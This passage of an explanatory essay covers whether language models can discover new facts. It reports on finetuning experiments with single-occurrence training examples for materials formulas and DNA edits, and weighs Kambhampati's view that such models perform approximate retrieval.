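M is the share of facts seen once and C is the calibration error, as in Kalai and Vempala's bound. N is the number of training statements, and the ceiling holds with probability 1 − δ. For β = 0.5, M = 0.3, C = 0.05, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the ceiling is about 0.19. A high ceiling does not guarantee discoveries. A companion result gives a lower bound, which shrinks if the model uses its guesses on implausible statements.

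To test the theory, the researchers finetuned two open models on known materials and asked them for the exact formulas of materials that entered a database later. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. As this share rose from 0 to 100%, both models recovered more of the later materials. A higher share of one-off examples also improved results when the models had to find single edits to DNA sequences that would produce a given level of gene activity.

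The gain persisted in a further experiment that held the number of distinct element combinations at 5,000, so that number does not explain it. But the experiment also changed how often the other combinations were repeated. With no single examples, each combination appeared twice. When 40% of the examples were single, the other 6,000 examples covered only 1,000 combinations, with six examples each. The models may have learned from these larger groups, which show how formulas vary within a combination, as well as from the single examples.

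Higher shares of single examples also produced more false formulas, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained for three or five passes instead of one, calibration worsened most at high shares and the trend in discovery disappeared.

This was a "discovery" only in a narrow sense, because the prompt supplied the elements, the desired properties and a partly masked crystal structure, and the model mainly had to work out the proportions. A formula new to the database could also have appeared in an older paper. The study shows that varied, non-repeating examples can help a model fill gaps near its training data. It does not trace the mathematical results of 2026 to facts that appeared once.

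### Whether this amounts to approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023), he argues that, unlike a database, which returns the exact record that matches a query, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so its output need not match any one document. Someone who does not know what the training data contain can then mistake retrieval for reasoning. He cites block-stacking puzzles as evidence. GPT-4 solved some of them, but its accuracy collapsed when researchers renamed the actions and objects without changing the logic.

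One could reply that the evidence from Ruis and colleagues fits badly with retrieval of answers, because the documents that influenced the model's reasoning mostly showed methods. A defender of the retrieval view could say that the model retrieves the method and fills in new numbers. This is coherent, but it treats much of what people do when they solve a textbook problem as retrieval, which makes it hard to say what result would count against the view.

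Another reply is that the failures came from older models. GPT-5, for example, applied changed rules of arithmetic with 96% accuracy when it had the rule and enough examples. Quanta Magazine's essay still treats the question as open, citing both the mathematical successes and a critique by Apple researchers, who reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions.

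Kambhampati's view leaves room for new results if a model proposes candidates and a reliable external checker tests them. The Jacobian counterexample fits this arrangement well because it is easy to verify. But a checker only removes wrong proposals, so it does not explain how the model came to propose an example that, in Tao's judgement, brute force would almost certainly have missed.
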